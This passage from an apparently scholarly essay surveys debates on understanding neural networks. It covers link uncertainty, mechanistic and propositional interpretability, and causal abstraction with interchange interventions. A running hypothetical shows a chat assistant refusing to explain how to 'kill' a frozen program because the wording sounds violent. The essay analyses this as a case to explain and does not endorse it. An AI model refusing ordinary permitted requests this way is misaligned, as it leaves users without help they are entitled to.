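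Saliency maps can still expose a bad model, as they did with the make-up and hair styles, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is good. If a map highlights the mole and not the surrounding skin, that rules out some mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the network is responding to the mole's colour, outline or size, or how it combines them. Sullivan wants the maps to help establish that a model is suitable, and a map that highlights the right area is not enough for that.

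### Weak and explanatory understanding

Räz and Beisbart's main objection concerns the word "understanding". They find that the networks in Sullivan's examples predict accurately, provide "how-possibly" explanations, and suggest hypotheses for further research. All three achievements are valuable, but Räz and Beisbart argue that none amounts to knowing why something happens.

A how-possibly explanation describes a way something could come about, as Schelling's model does for segregation. Sullivan says that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict many diseases with a single model. Räz and Beisbart reply that this is a fact about prediction, not about disease. Schelling's model offers a candidate mechanism for segregation, but Deep Patient offers none for schizophrenia. Their reply seems right, and it weakens the analogy between the two models.

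Räz and Beisbart conclude that Sullivan's thesis holds for a weak kind of understanding, which philosophers call objectual understanding. A person has it when they grasp how the parts of a subject are connected, even if the connections are only correlations or classifications. A biologist who learns to sort animals into species understands them better in this sense, even without an explanation of why the species differ. Networks can clearly help with this kind of understanding. Explanatory understanding requires a roughly correct account of why something is so, and Räz and Beisbart think that ignorance of the network gets in the way of that. As long as nobody knows what a network's success depends on, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons.

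They suggest that better mathematics would help. If a theorem guaranteed that a network makes few errors even in the worst case, the network would probably not be relying on accidental correlations. That depends on what the theorem covers. A guarantee for data from the same source as the training data would not have caught the asthma problem, because asthma patients in those hospitals did die less often.

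In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart sets out what explanatory understanding requires. A person must have a broadly correct explanation, accept it, have good reason to accept it, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Beisbart leaves open what makes something an explanation. An explanation might cite a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, or bring many different phenomena under one pattern of argument.

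He then applies these conditions to weather forecasting. Weyn and co-authors trained an ensemble of 32 networks whose global forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers put in almost no knowledge of how weather works. When such a network predicts a storm, its reasoning amounts to this:

1. The input correctly describes the weather at the start.
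2. Later weather depends on earlier weather in the way given by the function that the network computes.
3. Therefore the weather will be as the output describes.

The argument may well be sound, but its second premise amounts to little more than the claim that the network works. Perhaps someone could break that premise down into laws or causes, in which case the network would contain an explanation, but the forecaster can't know whether it does. By contrast, the programmers of a conventional simulation built in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. People know that those equations are among its premises even when they can't follow the billions of calculations. Beisbart therefore says the problem is the lack of an informative higher-level description of what the network does with information about the weather, not opacity in Humphreys's sense.

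One study seems to show that a network can supply such a description, but the researchers could recognise an explanation in the network because they had already supplied most of it. Lemos and co-authors trained a network on the observed orbits of bodies in the solar system and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network so that some of its parts stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

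He also argues that reducing link uncertainty would not be enough. People could have excellent evidence that a network tracks a correlation in the world and still have no idea why the correlation exists. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. She calls the obstacle mechanism uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the causal process behind the dependencies that a network finds. She compares networks to phenomenological models, which have a solid basis in data but don't reveal the mechanism. For example, the melanoma classifier has the best link of Sullivan's three models, yet nobody could learn from it why cancerous moles look the way they do.

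Beisbart allows that people can learn about causes by running a model many times. In one study, Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model on climate data and ran it with and without the warming influence of human activity. The model reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when they included that influence, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. Their model was not a neural network, but Beisbart thinks a network could produce similar results. Researchers who use this method need to know that the model gets the relevant correlations right and leaves out no important cause, but they don't need to know the details of how it works internally. Whether a model meets these requirements is largely a question about the link, so here Beisbart comes quite close to Sullivan.

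### Sullivan's later papers

Sullivan has also moved some way towards her critics. In her reply to Shech and Tamir, she says she never meant to specify which levels of a model people must know about. Her claim was that in actual cases people generally know enough about a model's high-level decision points, so the remaining problem is connecting the model to the world. She adds that a network does not usually explain anything by itself, but prompts an explanation that other evidence must then support.

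*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* also recognises an "internal" problem of opacity. On a common view, a model helps to explain something when it yields true statements about what would have been different, such as "without this pattern, the mole would not have been a melanoma". Modellers deliberately build such statements into a traditional model, but they have to extract them from a trained network and then check that they accurately describe how the network works. Sullivan holds that this check should be stricter when mistakes would do more harm. A classifier of sexual orientation needs closer inspection than a classifier of digits, partly because of discrimination against gay people and the history of judging character from faces.

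This is sensible advice about how much evidence to demand, but it doesn't change how much people know. They understand a digit network no better than a medical network of the same size and design, even if not understanding it is less worrying.

Sullivan's 2023 paper *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares neural networks to toy models like Schelling's, which can inform people about cities without resembling any city. To learn from such a model, people need a key for translating facts about the model into claims about the world. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama, for instance, is as informative as the original to someone who knows how to invert the colours. For a network, the translation takes two steps. An interpretability method turns the weights into features that people can understand, and a second key turns those features into claims about moles or patients. Sullivan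 grants that the key may be unknown, and says this may be where opacity becomes a problem.

That is a substantial concession, because for most networks nobody has written the key. Schelling decided that his coins would stand for residents, but no one decides what each unit in a typical network stands for. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that generic networks fail the more demanding philosophical tests for representing something, because the people who build them don't do the necessary interpretation. More relaxed tests risk becoming trivial. As a remedy, the paper proposes building theory into the network's design, which is roughly what Lemos and co-authors did with the planets.

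### General-purpose language models

Each network in Sullivan's comparison has one main job. Her requirement that people know the model's goal is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which can translate a contract, discuss a rash and write a poem.

One candidate is the goal of the initial training, which is to predict the next word or word fragment. This description is short and accurate, and even predicts some odd behaviour, such as GPT-4's letter-counting errors. But it isn't enough to predict how the model will respond to a question about a rash. Developers also train these models further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer, so predicting text is no longer the whole goal. "Give a helpful answer" covers more of what the model does, but reveals very little about any particular answer.

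Räz and Beisbart's point about the correct classifier is stronger for tasks such as summarising a report. For digits, the function f is too long to write down, but most pictures have one right label. A request for a summary has many acceptable answers and no official list of them, so there may be no single correct function for the model to approximate.

The other sources of knowledge are also weaker. Test results cover only the tasks in the test, while users can type anything. A basic saliency map covers a single output, so a 500-word answer would need at least 500 maps, each depending on the words the model had already produced.

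Link uncertainty can vary with the question asked of a single model, just as Sullivan found that it varied between three networks. A language model has a fairly direct link to how people write, since its makers trained it on people's writing. Its link to the causes of a disease is less direct, because it depends on what people have written about that disease, including their mistakes.

Beisbart considers whether extremely broad success might show that a network has learned real laws or causes. He doesn't object to this inference in principle, but he thinks it is inappropriate for present networks because they typically have a small range of applications. That reason doesn't apply to language models, which have a very wide range. But their training text already includes physics textbooks and medical journals, so a model may give a correct explanation because it has learned one that people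 wrote, which would be another case of "explanation in, explanation out" on a much larger scale.

McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that when scientists have only observational data, many incompatible mechanisms can fit it about equally well. McCormick concludes that neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a model has discovered the right mechanism, and considers language models especially hazardous because their fluent explanations are easy to mistake for evidence.

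By the strict definition, a language model isn't a black box at its highest level either, because people know its design, its training goal and a good deal about how it behaves. But a user with a specific question often knows only the prompt, the answer, and that the model is good at producing plausible text. That user is not much better off than someone who sees Schelling's boards before and after but has never heard the rule.

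### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of the dispute is verbal. Räz and Beisbart agree that networks can provide understanding if it includes knowing which things go together. If it requires knowing why, networks can fall short, and Sullivan herself says that Deep Patient can't be used to explain satisfactorily why a particular patient became ill. The two sides disagree about what to call the shortfall, and no experiment can show which label is correct. Sullivan counts reliance on a misleading correlation as a weak link, while Räz and Beisbart say that not knowing which features a network uses is a failure to understand the network. Both would tell the pneumonia researchers to find out whether the network uses asthma and whether asthma really lowers the risk.

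An experiment could measure how much opacity hinders people in practice. Researchers could train a readable model and an opaque one of equal accuracy on the same data, with a misleading clue planted in it, such as snow behind every wolf. They would give each model to a different group of scientists, along with the usual saliency maps and background knowledge, and count how many in each group found the clue. If Sullivan is right that modellers already know enough, the two groups should do about equally well. The pneumonia case suggests they wouldn't, but it is a single case, and nobody tried to examine the network.

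It is also a factual question whether a given network has a higher-level description that predicts its answers on new inputs, and whether people can use that description. Sullivan assumes that the answer is broadly yes for the networks she discusses. Saliency maps are weak evidence for this, and the answer could easily be yes for a skin-mole classifier and no for a language model.

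## Arguments about which level of description explains a network

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to kill a frozen program, and the assistant refuses, saying it can't help with violence. Someone could explain the refusal by tracing the parts of the network that produced it, by naming the kind of request that the network treats as dangerous, or by attributing beliefs and desires to the network. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about which of these would be a real explanation. Some doubt that a large network has any explanation short enough for a person to use. One way to compare their views is to ask what each kind of explanation would predict about another request, such as how to kill the lights.

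Part of the disagreement is about who the explanation is for. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes explanations for ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis, from explanations for scientists. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes a similar distinction and adds that scientists have to combine several experimental methods and test hypotheses. The user with the frozen program may need only a sentence, but a researcher who wants to fix the assistant needs more, and researchers disagree about what else the explanation should include.

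### Parts and how they are organised

Biologists often explain why something happens by describing the mechanism that produces it. To explain how a heart pumps blood, they identify the chambers and valves, describe what each one does, and show how their movements fit together. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this approach to neural networks. Researchers first split the network's overall job into smaller jobs (decomposition) and find the part that does each one (localisation). They may then build a working model from those parts to see whether it behaves like the original (recomposition).

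In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) count patterns spread over many neurons as parts of a network, as well as single neurons. Training produces these patterns without anyone planning them. Kästner and Crook want to know how a whole network is organised, because tools that explain one output at a time don't show what the network will do in a new situation. For example, the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered, but not why. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict others like it.

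Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of curve detectors in an image classifier called InceptionV1. The detectors involve about 50,000 weights across five early layers. Chris Olah and his co-workers traced the connections back to the input and found that neurons for simple patterns of light and dark feed neurons for lines, which feed neurons for curves. To check whether the detectors were only responding to a few particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that the curves' colour and whether they were filled in made no difference. One team member then set the weights of a blank network by hand to detect curves in the same way, and its detectors responded much like the trained ones. This is strong evidence for the team's account. But detecting curves is only an early step towards the classifier's decision about what a picture shows.

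A mechanistic explanation of the refusal might identify features that respond to the word "kill", violence features that those activate, and features that start an apology. It would predict that the assistant will answer if researchers switch off only the violence features.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, sets four conditions on explanations of this kind:

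- **Model-level:** the explanation is about the network itself, not the larger system of prompts, tools and other software around it.
- **Ontic:** the things it mentions really exist in the network and aren't just fictions that help people make predictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it leads from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible observation would show that it is wrong.

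"The assistant refused because its makers want it to be safe" fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it gives a purpose rather than a chain of causes. The model-level condition limits what an explanation can cover. If a separate filter in the chat service blocks a message before it reaches the network, even a perfect explanation of the network will miss the cause of the refusal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a complex system built around it.

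They also claim that trained networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. They argue that the world has regularities, which carry over into the training data. A network that does well on new examples must have learned some of them, developing internal structure in the process. Since that structure produces the network's answers, an accurate description of it explains those answers. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Matching the outputs isn't enough, because different steps can give the same answers, as they do in recursive and iterative factorial programs.

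If this is right, there is something definite that an explanation of a network can get right or wrong. But the argument doesn't show that people could understand what researchers extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "structure" to mean that a shorter description is possible, and they point out that compressing a computer file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. They also accept that a network may have memorised some of its answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb. To match an explanation to the activations, researchers also need a way to compare a step such as "the request sounds violent" with a list of thousands of numbers.

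The mechanistic account also doesn't specify which level of description to use. Rabiza notes that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that researchers stop at whatever level suits their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that the right scale depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing that a network is safe, for example, requires a more detailed explanation than trying to steer it roughly.

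Strict mechanists might object that a network isn't a mechanism. They expect an explanation to describe physical parts, and a network's neurons are usually just numbers in a computer's memory. Rabiza replies that an explanation can leave out physical details on purpose, and that philosophers already explain Turing machines, which are purely mathematical, by how their parts work. This reply seems good enough for explaining the refusal, since the assistant would refuse on almost any computer that could run it.

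### Between exact mechanism and vague summary

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, worry that descriptions of networks tend to be either too detailed or too vague. A complete record of the computation is too detailed. A remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" may be true of the chess program, but it is too vague for controlling the program or deciding when to trust it. They call the difficulty of finding a useful level between these extremes the "abstraction problem", and they don't think any one level is always right.

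The same problem arises in ordinary language, where most words that last are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. There is no word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one particular table, because people would hardly ever use it, and there are few words as general as "thing", because they convey so little.

Existing words may still fit a network badly. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. The label makes it easy to assume that the unit tracks what people mean by sentiment, especially for researchers who hope to find human-like ideas in networks. A new word, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), would remind them that the two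 probably differ in ways nobody has worked out yet. People can also combine new words with old ones, and Hewitt and colleagues have trained a language model to use a few new words in its prompts.

Suppose the assistant refuses every request that contains a violent verb, whatever the verb means in context, and answers all others. Researchers who call the refused category "harmful" will wrongly predict that the assistant will explain how to kill the lights and refuse a politely worded request for a poison recipe. If they call the category "harmful-M" and learn from examples what it covers, they can predict both responses correctly.

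Hewitt and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that larger models will come to share human concepts, which would close the gap between human and machine concepts without new words. They expect the gap to widen once machines do things that people can't. Another objection is that a long description in existing words can express any concept. They grant that this may be possible but say it would be cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is whenever one came up. This concedes a lot, since they claim in their title that people can't understand AI with the words they have. But people may not be able to use a description in practice if it is too long to keep in mind.

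Some researchers would prefer a complete map of a network's circuits and features. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this could scale to large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and that this was not enough to understand it, though such a map may well be useful. They also argue that if the goal is as little abstraction as possible, it isn't obvious where to stop. A network's layers and units can be described in terms of code, then silicon, and finally atoms, and nobody thinks atoms are the right level for studying machine intelligence.

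A new word doesn't explain anything by itself. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept before they understand it, and say that a good new word should name something people can only just understand. They cite a study that taught some of AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters. "Harmful-M" would explain the refusal only if people could learn to apply it to new requests and the network had one such category rather than a dozen overlapping ones.

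### Goals, beliefs and large-scale patterns

Even a complete list of the concepts active in a network can leave out which propositions the network represents. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. Philosophers call states such as belief and desire propositional attitudes, and Chalmers calls the search for them in AI systems propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes.

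A thought log could show that the assistant thought there was a 90% chance the user wanted to hurt someone, and had the goal of not helping with that. Or it could show that the assistant was nearly certain the user wanted to close a program, but had the goal of refusing any request containing the word "kill". The same concepts could be active in either case. But if the user explained that the program had frozen, the assistant with the mistaken belief would probably help, while the one with the crude goal would refuse again.

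Beliefs and goals belong to a high level of description, but Chalmers still wants researchers to look inside the system for them. He starts from radical interpretation, the philosophical project of working out someone's beliefs and desires from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour. David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to "solve for the rest". Researchers who study a network are close to the position of Lewis's interpreter, since they can read every weight and activation, but they lack a reliable method of getting from those numbers to beliefs and goals.

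One objection is that only things with minds have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this by widening the idea to "generalized" attitudes, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70. He also accepts that belief and desire may be crude categories that researchers will have to refine. Hewitt and colleagues similarly think existing words may not fit. The thermostat is an easy case, though, because it pursues one goal consistently. If the assistant refused to explain how to kill a program but explained how to kill a process, it would be hard to find a sensible set of beliefs and goals that predicted both answers.

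*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, gives a different reason for starting at a high level. They compare AI models to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation matters more than any one component.

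They also think that mechanistic research has a poor record. One study found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished with a different dataset. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that handled one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

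Not all of these disappointments support a higher level of description. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is a pattern across many neurons, so its failure is only weak evidence about whether such patterns are better than single neurons. Kästner and Crook even count representation engineering as mechanistic research, because it looks for the parts of a network that do particular jobs. The two sides may therefore disagree more about terminology than about what to study.

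Representation engineers could look for a pattern that appears when the assistant treats a request as harmful. If they suppressed it and the assistant then answered, they would have a useful way to control refusals, but they still wouldn't know why a question about a frozen program had produced the pattern.

Some researchers work at an even coarser level. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) predicts a theory that will relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology. It would mostly describe aggregate statistics, such as how a network's performance improves with scale. Such a theory could be very successful and still not explain why an assistant declined to answer a particular question.

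### The level as a hypothesis

Researchers usually decide whether to look for neurons, features or circuits before they start. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this choice is a hypothesis about the level at which the network works, and that finding something at that level isn't enough to confirm it. They say researchers should also look at the levels next to it. For example, if researchers find a neuron that responds to violent requests, they should check whether the rest of the network carries the same information without it. If they find a pattern across thousands of neurons, they should check whether a few of those neurons would be enough.

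The evidence so far doesn't favour one level of description in every case. Scientists could still read details of a task from activity in the prefrontal cortex after they excluded the neurons that responded selectively to those details. In artificial networks, how selectively a unit responds is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. But David Bau and co-workers found single units with a clear meaning and changed a network's behaviour by manipulating them.

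Even a successful intervention can be hard to interpret. When scientists temporarily silenced a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing broke down at once. When they permanently damaged the same region, the birds recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits further along, so its effect didn't show what the region itself did. The opposite can happen in language models, where later parts of the network may partly make up for a part that researchers have removed. If switching off one feature ended the assistant's refusals, that would show that the feature mattered, but not whether it detected violence or merely helped to start the apology.

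Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same when other things change. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, although the components carrying it out changed. Similarly, separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features, although the features as a group cover much the same set of directions. In these cases, the higher-level description is more stable.

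Researchers could try this on the refusal by training the assistant several times from different random weights. If every version used different neurons but refused requests containing the same violent-sounding verbs, the category of verbs would explain more than a list of neurons from any one version.

This is a better approach than settling the level by argument, but stability can't be the only test. "The assistant refuses some requests" would be true of every version but predict almost nothing. A strange refusal might depend on a quirk that only one version has, in which case the right description would be a detailed one of that version. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state exactly which behaviour they want to explain. They also warn that a pattern that looks stable with one measuring method may not look stable with another.

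### Whether any description is short enough

All of these approaches could fail if what a network does is too complicated for any description a person could use. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this case in AI Frontiers. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the paragraph is at least a billion times smaller. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably build a far smaller model. They add that any summary will leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

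That is a good argument against a short description of everything a model does. A description of a single behaviour has much less to cover, and Kästner and Crook point out that the same patterns recur many times within a network. For example, the 50,000 weights behind the curve detectors were summarised in a few English sentences.

Counting bytes is also misleading, because a description can rely on what its reader already knows. "It refuses anything that sounds violent" is short because people know which words sound violent. A computer without that knowledge would need a very long list. But such short descriptions only work where the network's categories are close to ones that people have or could learn. Unusual cases also remain a problem, as they did for the template rule describing Casper's digit classifier.

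Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for ideas that a network relies on but that people could never understand, however good the explanation. They think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant. The weak version of their assumption, which they call Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand most of a network's important behaviour, and the strong version is that people can understand all of it. They offer no argument for either version and present both as conjectures for others to prove or refute.

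Kästner and Crook are more confident. They note that scientists regularly invent concepts for unfamiliar things, and they see little reason to expect a network to contain anything people fundamentally can't grasp. A critic could answer that neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work. Kästner and Crook reply that networks are easier to study, because researchers know all the weights and can run any experiment. This advantage doesn't settle the matter, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the same complete access and find it puzzling that researchers still understand so little.

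The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is sceptical for another reason. Crook and Kästner's *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* quotes her view that even if neuroscientists could write out the equations inside a trained network, they would find them much harder to understand than older models, because the equations are non-linear and have many more terms. Crook and Kästner reply, much as Sullivan might, that such a network can still help neuroscientists understand the brain. But that doesn't help anyone understand the network itself, and Crook and Kästner grant that the networks that predict best may be harder to understand.

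Rabiza also warns that a correct mechanistic explanation may be useful to engineers and mean little to anyone else. He suggests giving different people descriptions at different levels, but says more experiments are needed to find out how well people understand them.

### Categories that researchers supply

Pafla, Larson and colleagues argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) that looking inside a language model is often the wrong way to explain its answers. In their view, people understand a system when they can act on it, see dependable results and fix problems when it goes wrong.

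They imagine a clinic that uses a simple score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of the protein troponin adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause unrelated to the heart subtracts 1. Patients with at least 2 points get priority. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5 while the troponin result is pending, and 2.5 if it comes back raised. The staff can see that the troponin result changed the decision. The clinic then adds a chatbot. When a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it replies that "it depends on the overall picture".

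By this standard, describing the assistant's neurons would not explain the refusal to the user, but saying that the word "kill" triggered it would, as long as changing the word reliably led to an answer.

This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is useful, but an explanation can be useful without being true. In another of their examples, a clinic's screen starts calling patients out of order, and the queue breaks down. An AI system lists its reasons, which doesn't help. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that the normal order will then resume. People sit down again. The announcement would probably have worked just as well if the clerk had been wrong about the accident, so passing this test isn't enough for someone who wants to know what a network is actually doing.

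Pafla and colleagues also object that a high-level description may not be true of the network. People can't study a vast network without dividing it into manageable pieces, and researchers may impose their own categories and then treat them as a discovery. The paper's example is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers sorted features by hand into groups with labels such as "capital" and "Texas", and concluded that the model first works out the state and then its capital. The study's method gave readable results for only about 35% of prompts.

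The danger is real, but researchers have to get their hypotheses from somewhere, and a category isn't false just because a person thought of it. Anthropic's researchers also checked their account by intervening on the features. If the "Texas" group represents the state, replacing its activity with the activity for another state should make the network answer with that state's capital. If the researchers had merely invented the label, there would be no reason to expect this. Even a successful test wouldn't rule out a different grouping that also passed it.

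## The mathematical test for a true high-level description

Causal abstraction is the mathematical theory behind tests like the one for Anthropic's "Texas" features. It sets an exact condition for a high-level description to be true of a network. Changes inside the network must have the effects the description predicts.

### Swapping a number inside a network

A causal model consists of variables and rules that each compute one variable from others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, units and outputs, and whose rules come from its weights. A high-level description can also be a causal model, with fewer variables. Intervening on a model means overriding one of its rules, usually by fixing a variable at a chosen value, and then running the rest of the computation as normal.

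Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One description is that it first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. Another is that it first computes T = b + c and then outputs a + T. Both give the right total for every input, so checking totals can't show which description is true. But they imply different outputs when someone changes the intermediate value.

For the base input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If S is set to its source value of 9 while everything else stays as it was for the base input, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

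To run the same test on the network, a researcher needs a hypothesis about where S is in it. Suppose the network has two hidden units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and outputs h₁ + h₂. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records that h₁ is 9, then runs it on the base input and overwrites h₁ with 9. The network outputs 12, as predicted. Replacing part of a network's activation on one input with its value on another is called an interchange intervention.

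Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition. Let τ be a function that translates states of the network into values of the description's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the description. The condition is that, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(network under i)) = Run(description under ω(i)).

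The left side is the result of intervening on the network and then abstracting, while the right side is the result of abstracting first and then intervening on the description. To compute the left side in the example, we overwrite h₁, run the network and read off S = 9, c = 3 and an output of 12. To compute the right side, we set S to 9 in the description, which gives the same three values.

The translation can throw away detail, which makes the description more abstract. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. For the first pair, x₁ and x₂, one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both units are zero if the two inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they aren't. The high-level variable "the first pair matches" therefore has only two values,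 although the units can take infinitely many.

One successful swap is weak evidence that a description is correct. Suppose the adding network has h₁ = a and h₂ = b + c, but a researcher wrongly believes that h₂ holds S. On the source input h₂ is 11, so the swap gives 1 + 11 = 12, which matches the prediction. They match only because a and c both happen to be 3 higher in the source than in the base. With (4, 5, 10) as the source, the description still predicts 12, but the network outputs 1 + 15 = 16.

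Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the description's prediction. The mistaken researcher's two swaps would score 50%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's test of Casper's digit classifier was similar, except that their account predicted that the label would not change.

### Learning where a variable is

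In trained networks, a high-level variable often has no unit of its own. Suppose a third adding network has the hidden units

h₁ = 2S − c and h₂ = S + 2c,

and outputs (h₁ + 3h₂)/5, which equals S + c. On the base input the units are 3 and 9, and on the source input they are 12 and 21. Swapping only the first unit gives an output of 7.8, and swapping only the second gives 13.2. Neither is 12, so a researcher who tried one unit at a time would conclude that the network never computes S.

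But S is present, spread over both units. It equals (2h₁ + h₂)/5, and c equals (2h₂ − h₁)/5. A researcher can convert the unit values to S and c, replace S with 9, keep c at 3, and convert back. Both units become 15, and the output is (15 + 45)/5 = 12.

The conversion is an alignment map, the function that says which parts of a network's activations play the role of which high-level variable. It has to be reversible, so that an edited activation can go back into the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual way of finding one, distributed alignment search. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the map learns:

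1. The researchers write down a candidate algorithm, pick a layer, and decide how many of the new coordinates will stand for each variable.
2. They run the network on a base and a source input and convert both activations with the current map.
3. They copy the coordinates for one or more variables from the source into the base, convert the result back, and let the network finish.
4. They compare the network's output with the one the algorithm gives under the same swap, and adjust the map slightly to reduce the difference.
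5. After many repetitions, they measure the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that they kept out of training.

The original version of the method allows only rotations, like the map in the example if its scale is ignored. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough for a trained network that compared two pairs of objects. An earlier team couldn't match groups of the network's neurons to the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", but rotating the activations first made a match possible.

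This is stronger evidence than finding that an activation contains certain information. A network could carry S without using it, in which case swapping S would leave the output unchanged. However, step 4 trains the map to produce the outputs the algorithm predicts, and a flexible enough map may learn to produce them whatever the network is doing.

### Why an unrestricted map can match almost anything

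Sutter and colleagues proved that this can always happen. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network, under swaps of values that actual inputs produce. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one. This holds for texts and digital images.
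- Different inputs always give different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but earlier research suggests that language models can produce nearly every output in practice.

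A network with two input bits, p and q, is enough to show how the proof works. Its task is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The network has two hidden units. The first, h₁, already holds the answer, and the second, h₂, holds a copy of p that nothing uses. The output is 1 if h₁ is above ½ and 0 otherwise.

This layer is clearly not partway through running the following algorithm, which stores V = p and then combines V with q to get the answer. We can match the algorithm to the network by numbering the four inputs from 0 to 3 and giving the activation for each input two new coordinates, both equal to that input's number.

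| Input (p, q) | Hidden units (h₁, h₂) | Output | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | (3, 3) |

The first coordinate will stand for V, and the second is spare. Either one is enough to identify the whole input. Swapping V from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1) changes the coordinates to (3, 1). No input produces that combination, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which activation it should correspond to, and the designer of the map is free to choose.

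The algorithm predicts that this swap gives V = 1 and q = 1, and therefore an output of 0. So the designer picks an activation that no input produces and that leads to an output of 0, such as (0, 7). The algorithm predicts an output of 0 for six of the twelve mismatched pairs of coordinates and 1 for the other six. The designer can assign the activations from (0, 2) to (0, 7) to the first six pairs, and those from (1, 2) to (1, 7) to the rest. Every swap now gives the predicted output, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

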